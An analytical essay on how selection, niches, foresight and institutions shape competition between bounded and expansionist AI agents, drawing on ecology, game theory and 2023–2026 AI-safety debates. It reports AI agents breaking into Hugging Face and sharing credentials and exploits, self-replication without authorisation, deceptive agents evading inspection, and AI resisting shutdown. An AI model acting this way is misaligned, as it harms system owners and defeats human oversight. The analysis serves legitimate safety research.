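# Foresight, commitment and designed institutions in competition between bounded and expansionist AI agents

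## Selection, niches, and bounded and expansionist agents

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as writing code, buying services or sending messages, without a person directing each step. Most current agents run on large language models. As agents compete for computing power, customers and money, some kinds become common and others disappear. Ecologists have long studied a similar process in plants and animals, and economists in firms. Their simplest models give little reason to expect that agents with modest goals can last beside agents that always seek more. But those models leave out the ability to see ahead, make promises and write rules, which AI agents and the people who run them have.

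A bounded agent has a goal that limited resources, scope or time can satisfy, so it stops expanding. Suppose a shop runs an agent that reconciles its accounts each month on a fixed computing budget. The agent stops when the books balance, and a budget ten times larger would give it nothing more to do. An expansionist agent uses whatever it gains to grow further, without ever having enough. For example, a trading agent might spend all its profit on more servers and run more copies of itself on them to earn more profit. The labels describe what an agent does with its gains and imply nothing about its skill or malice. The accounting agent may be very capable, and the trading agent may break no law.

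### Selection and the replicator equation

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass on their differences, and that those differences affect how many successors they leave. Biologists call these the Lewontin conditions, and nonliving things can meet them too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies them to legal systems, car designs and AI agents. Agents vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. Developers adapt new agents from earlier versions, and agents learn from one another and store what they learn. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace others.

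Biologists usually use "selection" to mean blind selection, in which a population changes because some variants spread faster, without anyone choosing the result. In directed selection, someone with a purpose decides which variants to copy, as a dog breeder does. Companies and customers choose many of the AI agents that spread, so selection among agents may be far from blind, but the arithmetic of growth is the same for both kinds of selection.

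Replicator dynamics express that arithmetic. Let x be a type's share of the population, f its fitness (the rate at which it produces more of itself) and F the average fitness of the whole population. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, writes the equation for AI agents as

dx/dt = x · (f − F) / F

Types with above-average fitness gain share, and those with below-average fitness lose it. Because x multiplies the whole expression, an absent type stays absent. The equation therefore describes how variants spread but not where they come from.

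Chassang, an economist, derives it from a farming game. Agents grow barley or hops, trade to brew beer, and then divide the beer between humans and the expansion of their own farms. Existing farms win new ones in proportion to the beer they have put into expansion. Each new farm inherits the winning farm's constitution, the short list of written principles that guides the agent's choices. If everyone trades freely, an agent that gives half its beer to humans has half the fitness of one that gives nothing.

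The same proportions apply to bounded and expansionist agents. Suppose both types are equally productive, but bounded agents reinvest half their output and use the other half for the purpose they exist for, while expansionists reinvest everything. In each round a new generation replaces the old one, with places going to each type in proportion to what it reinvested. The ratio of expansionists to bounded agents then doubles every round. If it starts at 1 to 99, it reaches 128 to 99 after seven rounds, making expansionists 56 per cent of the population. After ten rounds they are 91 per cent, even though the bounded agents do their work as well as they did at the start.

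These numbers are illustrative, and the speed depends on how fast the population turns over. In Chassang's simulation, 40 farms out of 100 change hands each round. At that rate, the same 1 in 100 would need about fifteen rounds to reach a majority. The assumption of half is also generous to the bounded side, because an agent that reinvested nothing once it had met its goal would leave no successors in this model.

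The example also illustrates evolutionary stability, a population's ability to return to its earlier make-up after a few agents of another type appear. A population of expansionists is stable in this sense because the ratio of bounded newcomers to expansionists halves every round. A population of bounded agents is not, since one expansionist newcomer in a hundred is enough to overturn it. A related concept, stochastic stability, applies to finite populations in which rare mutations never stop, and describes which make-ups are most common in the long run. A population can be evolutionarily stable without being stochastically stable, because one that recovers from any single small intrusion may still be overturned by an unlucky run of them.

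Chassang also ran the farming game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making the decisions. In the simplest version, all 100 farms began with a principle to return at least half their beer to humans, and they accepted nearly every trade. About 14 per cent of the beer reached humans over 100 rounds, and about 6 per cent in the last twenty. The direction of this result agrees with the replicator equation. But the model also revised the farms' constitutions every round, and each farm had a one-in-four chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch in light of the latest results. Principles about humans weakened, became conditional or were replaced by notes on seed yields. Some of the decline therefore came from the rewriting, and would have occurred even if generous farms had grown as fast as selfish ones.

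### Competitive exclusion and coexistence

If small advantages always compounded in this way, every habitat would end with a single species. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized this prediction as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". In his account, when two populations that do not interbreed live in the same place and occupy the same niche (what a species eats, and where and how it gets it), the one that multiplies even slightly faster eventually displaces the other completely.

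His illustration is a savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, drawing on each account in proportion to its size. The second depositor eventually owns everything, but how soon depends on the size of the advantage. With yearly compounding, the ratio between the accounts takes about 7,000 years to double, whereas in the earlier example the ratio between the agents doubles in a single round.

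Whether the competitive exclusion principle is a discovery or a definition has been disputed from the start. Hardin conceded that no observation could refute it, because an ecologist who finds two similar species living together will look for a hidden difference between them. He thought this acceptable because nobody can test Newton's first law in isolation either. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), published in the same journal a few months later, replied that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence. In experiments that Hardin describes, the biologist Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one, so exclusion can occur even when nobody can predict which species will survive.

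Nature also holds far more species than the principle seems to permit. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out in 1961 that most lakes contain many times more species of algae than limiting nutrients. Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, offers one solution, which is that an unlimited number of competitors can persist if the relative supply of two or more resources varies from place to place. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, showed that earlier proofs that a given number of species cannot live on fewer resources all assumed a linear relation underlying the species' growth rates. In their own model, any number of species can coexist on four resources. The weaker statement that Hardin gave as an equivalent of his maxim still holds: species that live together must differ ecologically in some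 respect.

Later theory turned "differ in some respect" into a comparison of two quantities, which *Species coexistence in a changing world* describes. A fitness difference is a gap in average competitive ability, which favours dominance by one species. A niche difference limits a species when it becomes common and protects it when it becomes rare. Competitors coexist when the niche difference outweighs the fitness difference. Without a niche difference, the fittest species excludes the rest.

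The Lotka–Volterra competition model, which dates from the early twentieth century, shows this balance in numbers. Let B be the number of bounded agents and E the number of expansionists. Alone, the available work and computing power would support 60 bounded agents or 100 expansionists; these are the carrying capacities. Let a measure how much an agent of the other type crowds an agent, compared with one of its own type. With r and s as the growth rates, the model is

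dB/dt = r · B · (1 − (B + aE) / 60)

dE/dt = s · E · (1 − (E + aB) / 100)

When a = 0.5, the two types share only some of the resources they live on. Growth stops when B + 0.5E = 60 and E + 0.5B = 100, which gives about 13 bounded agents and 93 expansionists. The population returns to this mix after a disturbance. When a = 0.9, the two types need nearly the same resources. 100 expansionists then use as much as 90 bounded agents would, but there is room for only 60, so the bounded agents decline until none remain.

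The tipping point is a = 0.6, the ratio of the two carrying capacities. Below it, each additional expansionist limits the growth of its own kind more than that of the bounded agents. At a = 0.5, it uses up 1/100 of the room for expansionists and 1/120 of the room for bounded agents. At a = 0.9, it uses up 1/67 of the room for bounded agents. The tipping point doesn't depend on growth rates, so faster reproduction brings the outcome sooner but doesn't change it. In the seven-round example, by contrast, both types drew on a single pool and faster growth decided the outcome. These figures are also illustrative and not measurements of real agents. Even in the favourable case, the bounded type ends with less than a quarter of the numbers it would have had alone.

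### Why a niche is harder to hold in software

Biological niches last because bodies involve trade-offs. *About Darwinian Demons, varying winners and lost losers in phytoplankton* describes an imaginary organism that is best at everything. Such a "Darwinian Demon" would drive all other species to extinction, so the diversity of life is indirect evidence that no organism can have every advantage at once. The same article notes that direct evidence for trade-offs is surprisingly scarce. Michigan State University's *evolutionary compromises drive diversity* reports computer simulations by Chris Adami and colleagues in which stronger trade-offs produced more diversification when resources were short. Bodies also change slowly. A finch with a heavy beak for large seeds cannot exchange it for a slender one, and its descendants would need many generations to evolve one.

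Much of this does not apply to software. An expansionist company that wants the accounting agent's customers can copy the agent's program or methods, or it can fine-tune a general model by training it further on specialised data. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that firms can already fine-tune commercial models and alter their behaviour in the process. In the Lotka–Volterra model, each successful copy raises *a*, and the bounded agents are displaced when *a* reaches 0.6, well before the imitation is complete.

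Methods can also pass between agents that share no ancestor. Chassang compares this to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, sometimes across species, and that help spread antibiotic resistance. Agents pass methods through text, code and files. His example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during which AI agents exchanged discoveries, login credentials and exploits on a message board they had improvised. The agents shared know-how, but he says the official reports do not suggest that they made full copies of themselves. For research on the replication of whole agents, *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) cites RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests of how far language-model agents can replicate on their own, and the May 2026 paper *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*.

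A further step would be for agents to redesign themselves to fit a rival's niche. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes this from the way agents already alter their surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams. A coding agent, for example, changes the code it will later work on. The paper, which is speculative, judged in March 2026 that systems that modify their own architectures and objectives in a closed loop did not yet exist. However, an agent can still lose its niche to a competitor that cannot redesign itself, as long as developers can modify that competitor.

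A bounded agent could also copy an expansionist through strategy-stealing, which means adopting a rival's method of gaining power while keeping one's own final goals. This would remove any lead the expansionist had in technique, but the expansionist would still reinvest more unless the bounded agent copied that too and postponed its own purpose.

Rapid change can also help competitors coexist. Klauschies et al. (2016) modelled a community of predators and prey in which every species could adjust its traits. Large, fast adjustments promoted coexistence, but very small or slow ones did not, because they left niche differences too weak to offset the fitness differences. A competitor that can change quickly can leave a crowded market as well as enter someone else's. However, *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* reports an experiment with yeast and the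 bacterium *L. plantarum* in which niche differences mattered much less. Across pairs of strains, the fitness difference accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation in how strongly the two coexisted, and the niche difference for under 9 per cent. A separate niche may therefore offer little protection once a competitor has become much stronger overall.

The closest evidence from AI is *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), in which a group of learning programs competed across several kinds of conditions. Only the best performer in each round was updated. The programs gradually divided the conditions among themselves, each becoming a specialist. The paper likens this to competitive exclusion and attributes it to the losers' inability to copy the winner's improvement. A small bonus for staying with a preferred condition sped up the division but wasn't necessary for it.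 So software can form niches, at least when the training procedure prevents copying. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to impose and enforce this restriction.

### Foresight, commitment and designed institutions

People have long imposed comparable restrictions on each other. Hardin observed that competitors understand that unrestrained competition ends with a single winner, and that those who doubt they will win try to restrain it. They form cartels, press for laws that limit price-cutting, or sell a slightly different product under the protection of patents and copyright. Societies pass anti-monopoly laws to prevent competition from ending this way. He called such arrangements "prosthetic devices of coexistence", each with benefits and drawbacks.

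Designed institutions are markets, rules or enforcement bodies that somebody sets up on purpose to change what competition rewards. A protected niche is a share of resources or activity that bounded agents keep because a commitment or rule secures it, even where open competition would take it. In the Lotka–Volterra model at a = 0.9, the bounded agents die out. If a rule held the expansionists to 40 agents, they would occupy the equivalent of 36 bounded places and leave room for 24 bounded agents. Unlike an ecological niche, which needs no enforcement, this one lasts only as long as the rule is enforced, because the expansionists could otherwise grow well past 40 and the bounded agents would again die out.

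Adopting such a rule in time requires foresight, the ability to predict how competition will develop and to act on that prediction. Beetles and bacteria have no foresight, but AI agents can reason about the future, which Chassang names as a limit of his comparison with bacteria. In the seven-round example, bounded agents with foresight would know, while they still made up 99 per cent of the population, that they were about to become a minority.

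They would also need some way to bind each other. A commitment is a restriction on an agent's own later choices that others can rely on. For instance, an agent might give up the ability to run more than a fixed number of copies. Others can rely on a commitment only as far as they can check it. Observability is how far one agent can tell another's goals or rules before dealing with it. The farming game assumes observability, because each agent reads its partner's constitution before a trade. Chassang counts this among the model's strong assumptions. A developer can publish a constitution, but outsiders may find it hard to verify that the agent applies it at every decision.

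Two hypotheses follow about how these additions affect the competition. The first is that they create niches that ecology lacks. Bounded agents and their owners foresee the takeover, bind themselves and their partners while they are still the majority, and set up rules that keep a place for limited goals, even though software has few natural trade-offs to protect it. The second is that they speed up the takeover. Expansionists can also predict, and one that foresees a limit has reason to grow before it takes effect. It can make binding agreements with other expansionists and use its gains to influence the institutions themselves. Hardin saw this danger in monopolies, which use their power to secure and extend the monopoly. The first hypothesis requires the 99 bounded agents to act together during the early rounds and agree on a rule they can enforce, while the second requires only that the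 one expansionist grow faster than they can agree.

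## Who selects AI agents, and how blind the selection is

The replicator equation shows what happens when some agents spread faster than others, but not why they spread. Agents in the farming game spread by reinvesting, whereas farm animals spread because farmers want them. Many domestic sheep cannot shed their wool and would do badly in the wild, yet farmers keep them in large numbers. If buyers and developers decide which AI agents to copy, they could favour bounded agents in the same way. A million shops might install the accounting agent, and each copy would still stop when the books balance.

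Bounded agents therefore need less protection if the people who select agents want bounded ones, can recognise them and are free to choose them. Researchers have debated since 2023 how far AI development meets these conditions.

### The argument that selection favours selfish agents

The dispute began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He first argues that AI agents will meet the Lewontin conditions, so selection will act on them. He expects many kinds of agent, because abilities improve gradually across many systems and because armies, companies and households want different things. Traits can persist even when nobody copies a model, because a developer who trains a new one from scratch still reuses the architectures and datasets that worked before.

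These conditions establish only that some selection will occur. Its strength depends on how quickly agents adapt, how many kinds there are and how hard companies and countries compete. Hendrycks thinks all three could plausibly make selection strong.

The second half of Hendrycks's argument is that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose one agent follows the rule "never break the law" and another follows "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first cannot. It gains whenever it uses these extra options, even if it may seldom do so.

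Selection also produces generosity in nature, and Hendrycks considers whether it would produce generosity between AI agents and people. Animals help partners who will repay them, but an AI far more capable than any human would have little to gain from human help. Animals also help relatives, which share many of their genes, but AI agents have much more in common with one another than with people. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but groups of AI agents alone might eventually outperform groups that include people.

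An agent can be selfish in this sense without being expansionist. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that an agent that hoards power can lose to one that gives some of it up to create other agents like itself. He also thinks an AI obsessed with making paperclips would fare badly among rivals without the obsession. His argument implies that selection will favor agents that are good at getting copied, which could include the accounting agent if buyers like it. Bounded agents are at a disadvantage only if agents get copied because of their own growth or something that goes with it.

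### Buyers as selectors

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that Hendrycks had paid too little attention to buyers. In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked why such an alarming argument came without a formal model, when these are common in evolutionary biology and economics. He wanted a model to include people who copy and recommend the AIs they like, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He accepted that some people might choose ruthless agents, but said he did not look for ruthlessness in the people he hired.

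Cowen also wanted the model to include principal-agent contracts, in which one party pays another to act for it, usually according to results. If an AI is indifferent to risk, its pay can depend entirely on results, and people may get the best available outcome. An AI that dislikes risk will do less than people would like, but still a fair amount. People may stop investing in an AI that does nothing useful, which is also a form of selection.

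The bonus in such a contract would give the bounded accounting agent little reason to work harder, because it has no use for money beyond its budget. The expansionist trading agent would work harder for the bonus and then spend it on more servers. People could get good work from expansionists with these contracts, but they would also be paying for the agents' expansion.

Chassang's farming game supplies a formal model, but in its simplest version the humans who receive the beer have no say in which farms spread. Hendrycks discusses selection by people in his appendix and doubts that it differs much from natural selection, because companies usually choose whatever keeps them competitive and so pass on competitive pressure they did not create. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

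### Domestication and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that this treats very different processes as if they were the same. They accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that a process can be more or less Darwinian. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", which place evolving populations along several scales, including how accurately traits pass to successors, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. A typical Darwinian population has many small variations and copies them accurately but not perfectly. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply at different rates but have no source of new variation.

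AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow improvements from each other, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers can replace large parts of a system at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that engineers direct the process intelligently. They partly understand what a change will do before they make it, and they can select for traits such as obedience.

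Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI agents to domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that control over reproduction distinguishes domestication. People decide which dogs mate, but most house cats choose their own mates and are only partly domesticated. Breeders usually kill dogs that attack people, or at least keep them from breeding. Ruthless competition to reproduce can therefore produce gentle animals.

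However, breeders also selected pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression towards other animals. Domestication produces the traits that breeders want, and some people who select AI agents will want expansionist ones. An investment fund might deliberately copy whichever trading agent grows most aggressively, and bounded agents would then lose even though the selection was directed.

Selecting agents is also separate from copying them. *Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies evolving robots by whether people assist with selection, reproduction, both or neither. The same classification works for AI agents, as these invented examples show.

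| | People choose which agents continue | Nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **People make the copies** | A company tests ten versions of an agent and installs the one it prefers | Technicians install new copies of each agent in proportion to what its existing copies earned |
| **Agents make the copies** | Agents start copies of themselves, and an operator deletes the ones she dislikes | Agents rent servers for copies of themselves, and each copy lasts as long as it can pay |

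The agents in the bottom right-hand corner have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way, because they would come to resist reprogramming and shutdown. Domestication offers only partial protection against going feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that return to the wild, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive there, yet some establish themselves anyway. AI agents have a comparable handicap as long as they depend on servers and accounts that people provide.

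### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an exchange about how close AI is to going feral. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published in April, warns that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, equates breeder scenarios with domestication and ecosystem scenarios with going feral.

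Boudry and Friederich argue that design makes evolution less Darwinian. In a press release, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says design could speed evolution up, because evolvable AI could pass on what it learns and improve itself deliberately instead of waiting for useful mutations. Both can be true. Intelligent direction restrains selection when it comes from people who want something other than an agent's spread. But Boudry and Friederich also say that self-improving AIs might later provide the direction, and those AIs might have different goals from their makers.

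Müller and colleagues call for complete central control over AI reproduction. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, their reason is that any imperfect control would favour the agents best able to escape it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Boudry responded in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. In his longer account, he accepts that developers already use repeated cycles of variation and selection to improve models and their prompts. But he classes this as domestication because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage.

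In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control. As AI systems grow more complex, breeders will have to judge them by outward behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Over ten million tasks, the fault will appear about a hundred times.

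In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that AI breeders will probably see only outward behaviour. He points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia, without knowing any genetics. But a dog breeder who overlooks a dangerous trait usually ends up with a few dangerous dogs, while a company that overlooks one may put it in every copy of an agent at once.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate with variations. Boudry replies that deployed language models only appear to deceive. He argues that deception in biology serves an interest. A moth with deceptive markings carries genes that become more common if the trick works, but a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

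This is more convincing for one model in one conversation than for a series of models. If users give high ratings to flattering answers and a developer trains the next version on those ratings, flattery spreads even though no model had an interest in spreading it. Neither Hendrycks's definition of selfish behaviour nor the distinction between bounded and expansionist agents requires such an interest.

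On how soon the danger might arrive, Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems replicated without explicit instruction and copied themselves without authorisation. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Because the stakes are high, they want regulation before the risk becomes obvious. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the benefits people give up, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He nevertheless supports their proposal to ban releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

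Boudry also doubts that feral evolution would end with a single winner. He notes that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that evolutionary arms races rarely end in permanent victory. The parasite comparison is only weak evidence that bounded agents would survive, because a parasite that exterminates its hosts usually loses what it lives on, while an expansionist may not need bounded agents at all.

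### When buyers see only performance

Breeding can favour bounded agents only if breeders can identify them. Suppose a shop compares two bookkeeping agents that are equally accurate and cheap. One stops when the books balance, and the other uses every spare resource it can reach to win more bookkeeping work. If the shop sees only the finished accounts, it can select for accuracy, but its selection is blind to the agents' goals.

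Hendrycks adds that selection can reward an agent for merely appearing useful. When people cannot check an answer, they may reward the one that matches what they already believe. Even a better-informed buyer could make this mistake if the agent knows more about the subject than they do.

Inspection can help even when it misses some expansionists. In the seven-round example, the ratio of expansionists to bounded agents doubles every round. Suppose buyers reject every agent they recognise as expansionist and never reject a bounded agent by mistake. If they recognise half the expansionists, the ratio stays constant. If they recognise 60 per cent, it falls by a fifth each round. If they recognise 40 per cent, it rises by a fifth each round, and one expansionist among 99 bounded agents grows into a majority after 26 rounds.

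This assumes that all expansionists are equally easy to recognise. If buyers catch 60 per cent of careless expansionists but only 10 per cent of discreet ones, the careless ones decline relative to bounded agents while the discreet ones gain 80 per cent a round. An inspection that would have worked on the original population therefore stops working as discreet agents replace careless ones. The escape problem that Müller and colleagues fear in AI reproduction can arise even when people make every copy.

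### When agents rewrite themselves and learn from one another

Some agents can change without anyone copying them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but want regulators to have something they can measure. They propose checking five properties of the whole system around a model:

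- whether it can replicate or start new instances on its own
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist
- whether it has ways to vary them, such as rewriting or further training
- whether rewards, benchmarks, market results or survival select among the variants
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud services

A shop's accounting agent might keep a file of instructions to itself, try a few changes each month, and keep those that save the shop money. It cannot start new copies, so it counts as domesticated if the test is control over reproduction. But its instructions persist, vary and undergo selection. An instruction to look for further savings sometimes saves money, but an instruction to stop when the books balance rarely does, so after a year of edits the agent may no longer have a stopping point. The owner chose the measure of success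 and the agent predicted the effect of each edit, but neither decided to turn a bounded agent into an expansionist one.

Repeated revision similarly weakened the farms' principles about humans in Chassang's simulation. Whether this counts as natural selection depends partly on the definition. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to support the view that populations can evolve by natural selection even if their members never reproduce. On that view, interactions with the environment need only change which variants are present over time. A rule that covered only the copying of agents would miss this kind of change.

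Agents can also pick up instructions from each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

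The incident is good evidence that methods can spread between agents without reproduction, but weaker evidence that goals can. METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly because they were interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and agents under evaluation may have had that interest before they exchanged any messages. They also came from the same company, so similar training could explain some of their agreement. The agents that joined the attack adopted a shared plan, but they might have done so without changing their final goals.

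Even so, the incident makes control over reproduction a weaker test of domestication, because people can control how many agents exist without controlling what the agents learn from one another. The incident also complicates Boudry and Friederich's claim that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations cross between lineages. Crossing makes it harder to say which lineage is winning, but a successful method can spread through many lineages at once. A method for gaining resources could spread this way among agents that began with bounded goals.

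### When a firm must match its rivals

A firm may understand its agents perfectly and still have little freedom to choose between them. Suppose two firms each pick a bounded or an expansionist agent to run their sales. If both pick bounded agents, each firm earns 10. If both pick expansionist agents, the agents spend heavily fighting over the same customers, and each firm earns 6. If only one firm picks an expansionist agent, it earns 14 and the other earns 2.

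Each firm earns more with the expansionist whatever its rival does: 14 instead of 10 if the rival chooses a bounded agent, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival chooses an expansionist. Both firms can work this out in advance, yet each ends up with 6 when both would prefer 10. If firms that earn only 2 go out of business, selection also acts on the firms, and the survivors will be those that chose expansionists, whatever their managers would have preferred.

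Hendrycks gives real and hypothetical cases in which people see where their choices lead, yet their combined choices produce an outcome that nobody wanted. A fisher may know that the fish population will soon collapse, but still profits from continuing to fish because one boat's restraint would make little difference. In a hypothetical war, leaders believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. They may knowingly accept the risk.

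These cases help show when selection by people differs in practice from natural selection. If a manager could choose a bounded agent and stay in business, her preferences affect which agents spread, and domestication is a fair comparison. If any firm that made that choice would fail, her preferences matter much less, and Hendrycks's description fits better.

Boudry and Friederich argue, by analogy with nuclear energy and aviation, that ruthless market competition need not produce the traits that blind selection tends to produce. Aviation partly supports them. Airlines compete hard, yet Hendrycks reports that commercial aviation deaths in the United States fell by 95 per cent over twenty years. He credits a regulator that must approve aircraft designs before they enter service. In the example of the two firms, a penalty of more than 4 for using an expansionist would make the bounded agent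 the better choice whatever the rival did. Both firms would have to face the penalty, because a firm that gave up its expansionist while its rival kept one would earn 2 instead of 6.

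## What foresight offers bounded agents

The two firms in the last example could foresee their costly contest, which no species can do. An agent with foresight can copy a rival's growth strategy, or it can agree with the rival to avoid a contest that would waste both sides' resources. In the seven-round example, the 99 bounded agents could reinvest everything for as long as the expansionist does, or offer it a settlement while they are still the majority.

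### Copying a rival's growth strategy

The idea of copying comes from the strategy-stealing argument in the mathematics of board games. Suppose both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. The second player then cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and afterwards follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The argument works without anyone knowing what the strategy is.

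In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) applied the idea to competition between people and AI systems that do not share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, people with similar resources have a strategy that would gain them about as much influence. That influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it. Suppose people and the AI systems loyal to them start with 99 per cent of the world's resources, and a disloyal AI starts with 1 per cent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the disloyal AI. If every group copies the AI's strategy, each should gain about as much influence as the AI does, and people should keep about 99 per cent of the total.

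For this to work, people must be able to discover the AI's strategy and carry it out as well as the AI can. The same moves must be open to both sides, and each side must gain only what the other loses. Christiano drew on Jessica Taylor's results about games of this kind, but those results are narrower than his conclusion. One covers a very specific type of game, and another assumes a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies.

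Christiano discussed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Making an AI safe may make it weaker, for instance if a person has to approve its actions. People need food and breathable air, so an AI could gain from a famine or a pandemic, while people could not use either against it. People also quarrel, follow laws and customs that an AI might ignore, and often do not know what they want in the long run. Those who care less about the distant future will probably end up with less influence over it. Christiano treated these objections more as a list of problems to solve, though some readers concluded that the assumption was too unrealistic to be useful.

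The total may not stay fixed either, because rivals can destroy resources as well as divide them. Suppose a bounded agent and an expansionist compete for control of a computer network. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning. An agent that attacks has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. The bounded agent could still do 70 per cent of its work if the expansionist won, but the expansionist would get nothing if the bounded agent won.

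Given the chance, the expansionist will attack, since 60 per cent is better than 50. The bounded agent can expect to do 42 per cent of its work if it waits for this attack and 60 per cent if it attacks first, but it can do 70 per cent if it surrenders immediately. It therefore surrenders, although both sides have the same weapons, and the expansionist wins control because the bounded agent is easier to satisfy.

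### Growing until secure, then stopping

Copying looks more promising when there is no such threat, because it can delay an expansionist majority. If the 99 bounded agents in the seven-round example reinvest everything, the ratio stays at 1 to 99 for as long as they continue, but they do none of the work they exist for. If they return to reinvesting half after twenty rounds, expansionists will be the majority seven rounds later, the same time it would have taken without the delay. The delay helps only if something changes in the meantime. Growth might reach a limit, or the bounded agents might reach a position they can hold with few resources.

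Space settlement is an example of growth that runs out of room, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit at about 5 billion parsecs, or 16 billion light-years. A civilisation that wanted the galaxies for some purpose could race outward until nothing was left to claim, and only then pursue that purpose. Carrying instructions for the purpose would put it at little disadvantage. If they slowed a probe by one part in a billion, the probe would be ten light-years behind after travelling ten billion light-years, and chance differences between routes would probably matter more.

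Copying could even give a majority more than its share. In Sandberg's simplest race, the group with more resources sends the same probes to the same destinations as its rival but gives them more energy, so it arrives first everywhere. If the smaller group concentrates on a few targets, the larger one can do the same, provided it knows the smaller group's plans. A bounded majority that acted as one group could therefore shut expansionists out completely, but if it waited until it was a minority, expansionists using the same method would shut it out.

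Computing power has no comparable frontier in sight, so a bounded agent on Earth has to decide how much is enough while its rivals are still growing. Suppose the accounting agent needs 1 unit of computing power for the books, plus a hundredth of its strongest rival's computing power to protect itself. While the rival has 10 units, protection takes a tenth of a unit. If the rival doubles every year, it will have about 10,000 units after ten years, and protection will take about 100 units, or 99 per cent of the accounting agent's computing power. If protection took only a ten-thousandth of the rival's computing power, the agent would reach that percentage between six and seven years later.

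An agent that uses strategy-stealing to protect a bounded goal keeps growing for as long as its rivals do. Its goal is still bounded, because it would stop growing if they did. That matters to anyone negotiating with it, since a settlement that removed the threat would also end its growth. But until then, it affects other customers who need the same servers just as an expansionist would.

An agent that suspends its goal for a long time may even lose the goal. If it spends ten years rewarding its own growth, it may no longer want to stop when it can. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that an agent may gain a competitive advantage by coming to value power for its own sake, after valuing it only as a means. The accounting agent that rewrote its own instructions lost its stopping point in a similar way.

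Some bounded agents also cannot postpone their limits. An agent with a fixed computing budget breaks its limit as soon as it imitates an expansionist. An agent that only has to finish the accounts by the end of the month has no use for influence next year, so it has no reason to act on what it foresees.

Critics raised a similar objection to Christiano, arguing that an AI that serves its user's short-term wishes has no long-term goal from which to derive a strategy. He replied that the AI could gather flexible influence for the user and leave the user in control of that influence. The shop's owner would then have to want the extra servers, even though she may have chosen a bounded agent to avoid paying for them. Strategy-stealing therefore suits agents with bounded goals better than agents with bounded methods.

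### Contests that every side would gain by ending

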